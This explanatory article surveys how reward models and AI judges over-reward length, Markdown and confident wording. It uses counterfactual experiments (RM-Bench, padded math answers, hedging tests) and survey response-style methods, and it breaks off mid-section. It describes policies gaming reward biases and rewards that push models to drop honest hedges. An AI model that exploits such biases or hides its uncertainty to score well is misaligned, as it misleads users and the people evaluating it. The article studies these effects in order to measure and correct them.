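# Separating style from substance in reward signals, with methods from the psychometrics of response styles

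## Reward scores, rating habits and two meanings of style

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. Developers sample answers from the model, collect ratings of which ones are better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People supplied the first ratings. Today an AI judge, a second language model instructed to score or compare answers, often supplies them instead. Public leaderboards also use similar ratings to rank finished models.

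Developers want ratings of a language model's answers to reflect substance, meaning whether an answer is correct, complete and relevant. But ratings also vary with surface features such as length, lists, bold type, emoji and hedging phrases. Survey researchers have a related, much older problem: a tick on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" reflects both a person's opinion and their habits in using such scales. Statisticians have built models to separate the two. Whether those models help with language models depends on the difference between two meanings of "style", the surface features of an answer and the habits of the person rating it.

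### From ratings to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several ways to collect preferences. In the most common one, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Other interfaces ask for a score on a single answer, such as 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or just a thumb up or down. Single scores can also be turned into pairs. UltraFeedback, an early and influential set of AI-made ratings, matched the top-scoring answer to each prompt with a random lower-scoring one. Whatever the scale, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won.

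They then fit a reward model to these wins and losses. This is typically a language model with an extra output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score $r$. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. From this difference of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\ln P$ for each one, where $P$ is the probability the formula gave that choice. If the rater picked A, this loss is 0.31, and the training step widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31, and the step pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard.

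The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. The formula also has no term for the rater, so it treats choices by hundreds of people as if one person had made them all.

### What a policy does with the score

The model in training, called the policy, now learns to produce answers that score well. The standard objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

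where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that maximises this objective exactly: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

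This matters for small biases. Take two answers of equal substance that the starting model produces equally often, and suppose the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.2. As a prediction about raters that is close to nothing, since it means they pick the longer answer 55% of the time. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the longer answer about 7.4 times as often as the shorter one. (Actual training stops somewhere short of the optimum, so the real shift would be smaller.)

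Best-of-N sampling uses the score without changing the policy. The developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first is kept. But if the reward model adds 0.3 for bulleted lists, putting the third answer's content in a list raises its score to 0.8, and it is kept instead. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, or skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). With DPO, any accidental pattern in the pairs can still affect the policy.

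Optimizing a policy hard against an imperfect reward score eventually stops making it better. Lambert recounts an early experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and scored its outputs with both. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's.

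### Why a by-product of good answers earns reward

A reward model learns from texts and labels, without a direct measure of quality, so using any feature of the text that predicts the label lowers its loss. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of winning answers are longer than the losing ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

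They also show that ordinary training cannot always distinguish a feature that influences preferences from one that is merely correlated with it. Write the log-odds that A beats B as $aS + bL$, where $S$ is the difference in quality and $L$ the difference in length. If the difference in length is always proportional to the difference in quality, so that $L = kS$, the log-odds become $(a+bk)S$. The data then determine only the sum $a + bk$, so a model in which length has no influence fits exactly as well as one in which only length matters. Exact proportionality is an extreme case, and real data help training separate the two effects better than this. Still, Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier results on the same weakness, which show that many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons and that a larger sample does not by itself solve the problem.

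The problem predates chatbots. In the video game *CoinRun*, the coin always lies to the right, so agents that should learn to fetch the coin can learn to run right instead. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) borrows this example from earlier work. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) documented reward models in simulated control tasks that predicted held-out preferences well but produced poor policies. On several tasks, more data did not help.

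*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) provides an example from language. One of its training sets, a control, rewarded the politer of two answers. The politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words. Before training, the reward model's preference between two answers was almost unrelated to which one hedged more (a rank correlation of 0.07). After training, the correlation was 0.26. Length, hedging and exclamation marks varied together in that training set, so the correlation does not isolate what the model learned. It does show that the model became more sensitive to hedging after training on data that rewarded politeness.

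### Response styles in surveys

Response styles, as Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define them, are tendencies to answer survey questions in certain ways "regardless of the content". Their review covers eight. Most research concerns four of these:

| Response style | The habit | Typical effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agreeing with any statement | Raises averages, strengthens correlations |
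| Disacquiescence | Disagreeing with any statement | Lowers averages, strengthens correlations |
| Midpoint responding | Choosing the middle of the scale | Pulls averages to the middle, shrinks variance, strengthens correlations |
| Extreme responding | Choosing the end points | Increases variance, weakens correlations |

Response styles can create a spurious correlation between two questionnaires, because people who tick high boxes on everything score high on both. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a marketing study by Baumgartner and Steenkamp in which health consciousness correlated with ethnocentrism at 0.28, for no obvious reason. When the researchers controlled for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02.

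These habits depend partly on the respondent's personality and partly on the survey. Studies have found the same person's acquiescence fairly stable over four years. But telephone surveys draw more agreement and more extreme choices than paper or web surveys, so the effect of switching survey methods can be mistaken for a change in the respondents.

Researchers who study exam marking use a related concept called rater severity, which is how low a rater scores on average compared with others who mark the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve models' scores correlated about equally with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), but the harshest and mildest models differed by 219 points. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with human scores, so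 the usual check on an AI judge, which is that correlation, would have missed the largest difference between these models.

### The rater's habit and the text's features

A response style belongs to the rater and concerns the use of the scale. A surface feature belongs to the text under rating. People call both "style", and both contaminate ratings, but they contaminate them differently. A bare-bones equation makes the difference visible. Let the rating that rater $i$ gives to answer $j$ be

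$$y_{ij} = q_j + h_i + t_i\,\ell_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the substance of the answer, $h_i$ is the rater's habit (severity, in this simple case), $\ell_j$ is the answer's length, and $t_i$ is the rater's taste for length. When one rater compares two answers, the habit cancels:

$$y_{iA} - y_{iB} = (q_A - q_B) + t_i(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

A preference for longer answers does not cancel out when two answers are compared. For example, suppose a short answer scores 6 for substance and a long one scores 5.5, but the long one gets a bonus of 1 for its length. A lenient rater who adds a point to everything gives them 7 and 7.5. A severe rater who subtracts a point gives them 5 and 5.5. The worse answer scores higher both times, and still would after a perfect correction for severity.

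Severity shifts ratings and extreme responding stretches them, but neither changes their order much, so the pairwise comparisons behind most reward models already remove much of what a survey correction would. Scale habits can still affect the comparisons, for instance when different raters score the two answers in a pair, or when a rater who favours the midpoint declares many ties. They can also have an effect when the developer keeps the strength of each preference. Lambert describes how Meta, when developing its Llama 2 models, added a margin to the loss that depends on how strongly raters favoured the winner. Under that loss, the reward model has to put a wider gap between scores for a rater who always picks the end of the scale than for a cautious rater with the same opinions.

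There are then two ways to carry the survey idea over to language models.

In mapping (a), the human raters or AI judges are the respondents and their scale habits are the nuisance, which is close to the original use. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat annotators as survey respondents and list the assumptions behind RLHF: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the signal when raters disagree. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is broader than response style, since it includes people who have no opinion and give a rating anyway. AI judges also have scale habits, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which they bunched their scores toward the centre of the scale. Language models show the same pattern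 when they fill in questionnaires. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), gpt-5.4-mini chose an extreme option 2.4% of the time, compared with 27% for humans.

In mapping (b), the reward model is the respondent, the answers are the questionnaire items, and the habit is the reward model's sensitivity to a surface feature, meaning how far its score moves when that feature changes. A bonus for lists resembles acquiescence because it raises scores whatever the content. But the fit is looser, because acquiescence affects responses to every statement alike, whereas the effect of a sensitivity to length depends on how long each answer is. Survey models also estimate habits by comparing many respondents on the same items, and a single reward model is only one respondent.

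Mapping (b) can more directly borrow the logic of the reversed question. Someone who agrees both that they love parties and that they hate parties is showing a habit of agreeing. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ in one property and, as nearly as possible, in nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an attribute as the average change in reward when that attribute changes and everything else in the answer stays fixed. It warns against estimating this effect by comparing average rewards for answers with and without the attribute. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, that comparison can show a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment.

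The two mappings are connected through the training data, because a reward model learns its raters' preferences. Comparing raters can show who favors length more than the average rater does, but not whether the average preference is itself too strong, because the ratings don't distinguish a preference that every rater shares from quality.

### Substance needs a stated target

Calling a reward score "too high" also requires a standard. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. This definition is exact, but whether a feature meets it depends on how someone specifies the true reward and on which answers are in the collection.

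Length is hard to classify as style or substance. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for one standard deviation of extra relevance to the prompt. The preference for length is not necessarily a bias, because the median answer was only 57 words long, and at that size another sentence may well contain something the asker wanted. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, but the study did not measure whether they were. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

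Lambert goes further and argues that style is closely tied to the information itself. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer in training. It climbed ten places on the Arena leaderboard, where members of the public vote between pairs of answers, and he thinks the extra length actually helped the voters. Hedging can also affect the substance of an answer, since "This is probably a viral infection" is better than a flat statement when the evidence is thin but worse after a test has settled the matter.

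Asking raters for "helpful" answers does not supply the missing standard. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Anyone who claims to have removed style and kept substance therefore has to name the target, such as correctness on questions with known answers or the satisfaction of the person who asked. The choice matters because a correction that removes the worked example from a right answer leaves it just as correct but may make it much less satisfying to that person.

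## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the content

Counterfactual pairs, which present the same content in two ways, are the most direct way to measure how much presentation affects a rating. For example, researchers reformat an answer as bullet points or pad it to twice its length, then measure how much the score changes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual way to study bias in AI judges.

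A reward model might score answers slightly higher for using bullet points and still rank every right answer above every wrong one, so a score that changes with presentation isn't necessarily a serious fault. The more demanding experiments therefore pair a well-presented wrong answer with a plain right one and count how often the wrong one scores higher.

### RM-Bench

Early benchmarks for reward models often paired a good answer from a strong language model with a bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognizing the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took both the right and the wrong answer from GPT-4o for about four-fifths of their prompts. For 529 math problems and 228 programming tasks, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly, checked the results against known solutions or unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong answer. For 129 factual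 chat questions, they prompted a model to insert an error into a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. The other 441 prompts concern safety, and the right answer either refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming. For the harmful requests, the wrong answers came from an uncensored version of Llama.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had it strip the formatting from each answer without altering the content, and then summarize the plain version. Each right and wrong answer therefore exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In the chat questions, the right answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens respectively.

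Three versions of the right answer against three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

A preference for long, formatted text makes a reward model more accurate on the easy comparisons and less accurate on the hard ones. Random guessing is 50% accurate at every difficulty level.

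In one of the paper's examples, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly links Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Four of them give an idea of the range:

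| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average of all, and it did worse than a coin toss when the wrong answer had the more elaborate presentation. On hard math comparisons it was right 28.4% of the time. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. An accuracy of 74.7% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1 between right and wrong answers. A presentation advantage raises the gap to 2.1, and a disadvantage lowers it to about −0.1. So for this model a fancier presentation was worth about as much as being right. (The conversion treats all prompts as equally difficult,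 so it's only approximate.)

BTRM-Qwen2 and SOLAR have almost the same average score, but BTRM-Qwen2 is biased toward formatted answers and SOLAR toward plainer ones. SOLAR therefore does better when the right answer is the plainer one. The average doesn't show this difference because a bias toward formatting tends to raise scores on easy comparisons, where the right answer has more formatting, about as much as it lowers them on hard ones, where the wrong answer does.

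Giving a reward model separate scores for length and correctness does not guarantee that the correctness score will separate right from wrong answers. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety prompts. In math and code, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily.

Policies tended to perform better on math, code and safety tasks when they were trained with reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench.

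The hard comparisons are more open to dispute in chat than in math. In chat, they pair a correct 40-token summary with a wrong answer of 400 tokens or more, which may contain much true and useful material besides its one error. RM-Bench ranks the summary higher because of that error. This is reasonable if the target is factual correctness, but shortening the answer probably removed some substance as well as style. Even in the "normal" chat comparisons, the detailed wrong answers are somewhat longer than the right ones, averaging 406 tokens versus 351.

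### From favoring length to penalizing it

These scores are for reward models from 2024. Developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer reward models, all near the top of the leaderboards, and one from 2023 built on the small language model DeBERTa.

The researchers used school math questions from the GSM8K dataset. A small Llama model tried each question 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution "in a much more verbose way", which brought the average to 477 words. The reward model scored the incorrect solution against the concise correct one and against the verbose correct one. If padding doesn't affect the scores, the correct solution should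 win equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths matched, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long text in a comparison where the longer solution happened to be correct. With the four newer models, padding a correct solution lowered its win rate against an incorrect one by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. The AllenAI model scored the incorrect solution above the padded correct one 44% of the time, up from 19% when the correct one was concise.

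A good reward model should arguably give a lower score to an answer that uses three times the necessary words on a school math question. Fein and colleagues allow for this, requiring only that verbosity by itself never put an incorrect answer ahead of a correct one. By that standard, the newer models overcorrect for verbosity.

A simple correlation between length and score would have suggested the opposite bias. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, all five models gave longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the AllenAI model, which had penalized padding the most. Longer answers in that collection may be better, or the model may penalize length in math and reward it elsewhere. Either way, a developer who saw only the correlation might have added a length penalty to a model that already penalized padding too heavily.

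Fein and colleagues also looked for a less obvious feature, the manner of writing of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers, written by 24 language models, and computed how probable each text was under each of ten others. Let $s_m(y)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ under model $m$, divided by the answer's size in bytes. Some text is predictable for every model, so they subtracted the median over the other models:

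$$\Delta s_m(y) = s_m(y) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y)$$

A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. If the reward model's scores depended only on quality, one might expect them to be nearly unrelated to $\Delta s_m$. The rank correlation between the two averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for each of the five reward models, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

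This is weaker evidence than the math test because nobody rewrote the text. Text typical of a capable model may earn more reward because capable models write better answers. But if the familiar phrasing itself earns the reward, the choice of reward model would favor some policies from the start, including any that already write that way.

### AI judges

An AI judge is given instructions instead of a trained scoring layer, so a developer can try to reduce its bias by changing those instructions. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judges that were current in the spring of 2025 and are now at least a generation old.

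For each of 50 questions, a language model wrote the same content once in Markdown and once in plain prose, so the proper verdict is a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which removes any advantage from being listed first. Soumik defines "style bias" as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no net preference and 1 means Markdown always won. A second set of pairs matched answers averaging 64 words with expansions averaging 178 words that were meant to add no new facts.

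| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Longer over shorter, with combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Formatting mattered more than length for four of the five judges. Being listed first hardly mattered, with scores of 0.04 or less. Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter answers by a margin of six verdicts out of 50, which may be noise. The judges did favor longer answers when the extra length was useful. When the shorter answer was a long one cut to about 40% of its length, all five picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

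A preference for Markdown may not be a mistake, since headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, and the preference was strongest for technical answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for math questions, but Claude had no net preference in creative writing. To compare the judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer rated 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would be formatted. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The judges do seem to prefer formatting more strongly than people do, but the human baseline is weak. Sixty verdicts leave a wide margin of error (roughly 44% to 70%), and the two people agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Soumik left out the ratings of a third volunteer, who showed a clear rating habit by picking the first-listed answer all 30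 times with the same stated confidence.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for Markdown most consistently, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the preference remained. None of the methods reliably reduced the preference for length.

The results for the combined prompt in the table are harder to interpret. This prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, runs twice with the order of the answers reversed, and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree. On 400 comparisons with human labels, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but it also moved both judges toward padded answers. People may favor length themselves, in which case a judge can match them better by favoring length too. Or the prompt may produce more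 decisive verdicts, which would cause errors on pairs where a tie is correct. In either case, better agreement with people does not show that a judge has become less sensitive to presentation. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the same prompt cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

People can also give presentation too much weight. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) gave crowd workers, experts and language models a set of deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating several dimensions separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, helped the language models, especially with factual accuracy, but did not significantly help the crowd workers.

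Other experiments test features besides length and Markdown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias, including appeals to authority, sentiment and assertive wording. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (called Skywork-Llama-8B above) and the AI judge Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each highly susceptible to several of them.

A list prepared in advance can still miss features that nobody suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint of November 2026 from Microsoft and Yonsei University, extracts features that might explain why judges and people disagree. It then adds those features to answers on which the judge and people had agreed, and counts how often the judge changes its verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the search used 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive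 list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%.

Some of these features are hard to call presentation. An answer that focuses on implementation probably gives the asker different information, and a *comprehensive* list may contain more than the original did. A reversal rate also needs to be compared with how often the judge reverses itself after a rewrite that changes neither the content nor the feature being tested.

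GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list edit, the largest effect for that judge, yet it scored as nearly neutral in Soumik's test. The difference between the edits may fully explain this, but Soumik's score also lets opposite preferences cancel. GPT-4o favored Markdown in factual questions (+0.40) and math (+0.35), and prose in creative writing (−0.45). The average of +0.10 does not show these opposing preferences, whereas a count of reversals would include both.

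### Is hedging style or substance?

Adding bullet points to an answer doesn't change its claims, but adding a hedge does. A reader told "I think the answer is 42, but I'm not sure" has more reason to check it than a reader told "The answer is 42."

The value of that advice depends on when the model hedges. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and hedges half of them. If the unhedged answers are right 90% of the time and the hedged ones 50%, the hedge shows the reader what to check and is part of the substance. If the model hedges at random, both kinds are right 70% of the time and the hedge is only style. A reader has to look at many answers to tell which is the case. For the same reason, comparing an answer with and without its hedge cannot by itself show that a reward model is biased. Someone first has to decide how a hedge ought to affect the score.

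Fein and colleagues state the ordering they want. Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. For a reward model that is capable at the task,

$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

A correct answer should rank above an incorrect one, however either is worded. The unhedged correct answer ranks first because hedging makes a correct answer less useful, and the unhedged incorrect answer ranks last because it confidently misleads the reader.

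A little algebra shows why the bottom of this ordering matters so much in training. Let $a = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be the cost of hedging a correct answer, and $b = r(I+U) - r(I)$ the gain from hedging an incorrect one. If a policy has probability $p$ of being right, hedging raises its expected reward when $(1-p)\,b > p\,a$, which means when

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the policy maximizes its expected reward by hedging whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. So a reward with the proper ordering can train a policy to hedge when it is unsure. But if hedging lowers the reward for a correct answer and doesn't raise it for an incorrect one, it never increases the expected reward, however unsure the policy is.

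Fein and colleagues tested real reward models on answers to questions from four benchmarks, beginning the answers with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The first two columns of results below come from MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects, and the last is the average over all four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Hedged incorrect beats flat incorrect | Hedged correct beats flat incorrect | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge |
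|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |

The average loss over the five models is 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, three of the five score an unhedged incorrect answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. The first column is more worrying for training because it shows that $b$ is usually negative. Skywork-Llama-8B scores the hedged version of an incorrect answer higher only 2.4% of the time, so a policy trained on that reward would have almost no incentive to express doubt.

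Hedged answers in ordinary text are probably wrong more often, so a reward model that cannot check an answer could reasonably treat the hedge as a clue. If that fully explained the penalty for hedging, the penalty should shrink when the model can already identify the correct answer, or at least depend on what it can identify. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly, and the penalty hardly depended on this. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% when it did not. The AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, is an exception, with 84.6% and 23.5%. Hedging also becomes a less reliable clue once a policy trains on the reward, because the policy can raise its score by deleting the hedge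 without getting any more answers right.

The test uses one rather blunt phrase and questions with a single correct answer. It does not measure how reward models treat a doctor's "this is probably viral", where the doubt is specific and the truth may come out only later.

A related test replaces the hedge with a label. Fein and colleagues appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer, then recorded which label earned the most reward and whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer without a label. A well-calibrated reward model should favor "high" on the questions it gets right and lower labels on the others. The rank correlation between the favored label and the model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.00 for DeBERTa. An earlier experiment by other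 researchers had used ratings from 0 to 10. Fein and colleagues chose words because some of the models favored particular points on a rating scale, which is close to what survey researchers mean by a response style.

The label results also suggest that confident wording carries both information and bias, in proportions that differ between models. When the researchers removed the direction associated with stated confidence from the models' internal representations, the correlation rose to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing it at half strength left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. A correction that treats all confident language as style will therefore discard useful information in some models. A length penalty has a similar weakness, since hedges add words.

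### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

The hedging pairs come from a template, so the two versions differ only in the opening phrase. Most of the other experiments use a language model to rewrite the text, and language models rarely change only what the instruction names. They may also fail to make the requested change. In Soumik's length test, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original in 16 of 50 pairs. An earlier analysis had identified the longer version by its position in the pair, so Soumik had to recalculate the scores using actual length.

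Reber and colleagues propose rewriting a text twice to deal with the side effects of rewriting. They observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is told to do, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the requested change with the effect of better spelling. They therefore ask the model to undo the requested change in a second rewrite, and compare the two rewrites. Because the model has corrected the typos in both, better spelling no longer affects the comparison.

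Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for a list and 0.5 for clean spelling, and a prose answer with typos scores 2.0.

- The original, in prose with typos, scores 2.0.
- The first rewrite, as a list with the typos fixed, scores 2.8.
- The second rewrite, back in prose and still without typos, scores 2.5.

Comparing the first rewrite with the original puts the effect of the list at 0.8, nearly three times the correct value of 0.3 obtained by comparing the two rewrites. If the original list has typos, it scores 2.3 and its prose rewrite scores 2.5, so a single rewrite would suggest that list formatting lowers the score. Turning the prose back into a list raises the score to 2.8, which again gives an effect of 0.3.

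The side effects show up in practice. Reber and colleagues took answers from a standard preference dataset, reversed their sentiment and then reversed it back. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, as they should have if only sentiment had changed.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many double rewrites gives the correct effect under two assumptions. The side effects must have the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is no more likely to fix typos when it adds a list than when it removes one. They must also add to the reward independently of the feature under study. If clean spelling raised the reward only in lists, the subtraction would no longer remove its effect.

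Typos fit the first assumption well, but length doesn't. A model that lengthens an answer has to add something, perhaps an example or a caveat, and a model that shortens one has to leave something out. These side effects depend on the direction, so they may not cancel. The wording of the instruction also matters, because asking for a more helpful answer and asking for a more helpful answer with additional relevant information are different interventions that may have different effects.

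Removing lists from answers that had them can have a different average effect from adding lists to answers that did not, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately. If lists appear mostly in recipes and installation steps, removing them may make those answers much worse, while putting a condolence letter into bullet points does not improve it. The estimate for adding lists is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how much reward a policy could gain by adding them everywhere.

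None of this overturns the main results, but it limits how precisely we can interpret them. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench often pair a right answer that has been edited once or twice with a wrong answer in GPT-4o's original wording. If summarizing made the right answer clumsier or dropped a step of the working, the editing caused some of the lost accuracy. The padded math solutions of Fein and colleagues carry a similar risk, since the small Llama model that wrote the extra text could have made a mistake while explaining a step at length. Having that model shorten the padded solutions again, and checking both rewrites for errors, would show how much of the 7.5 to 25 points comes from length alone.

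## How survey researchers model response styles

The experiments in the previous section change a text and record the effect on its score. Survey researchers can't do the same with a person, because they can't switch off a respondent's habit of agreeing and ask the question again. But they can change the question, or ask many people many questions and look for the pattern that a habit would leave in the answers. Most survey methods for separating style from opinion do some of both.

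### Reversed statements

The simplest method is balanced keying, in which half the statements in a questionnaire are reversed. A questionnaire on extraversion might include "I make friends easily" and the reversed statement "I prefer to be alone" (both examples are from Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*). Before adding up the responses, researchers flip the scores on the reversed statements so that a high score always means more extraverted. On a five-point scale, they do this by subtracting each score from 6. A habit of agreeing then raises the scores on half the statements and lowers them on the other half.

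Take someone who adds one point to every response:

| Statement | Honest response | Score | Response with habit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I make friends easily | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I enjoy parties | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I prefer to be alone (reversed) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Small talk tires me (reversed) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **14** | | **14** |

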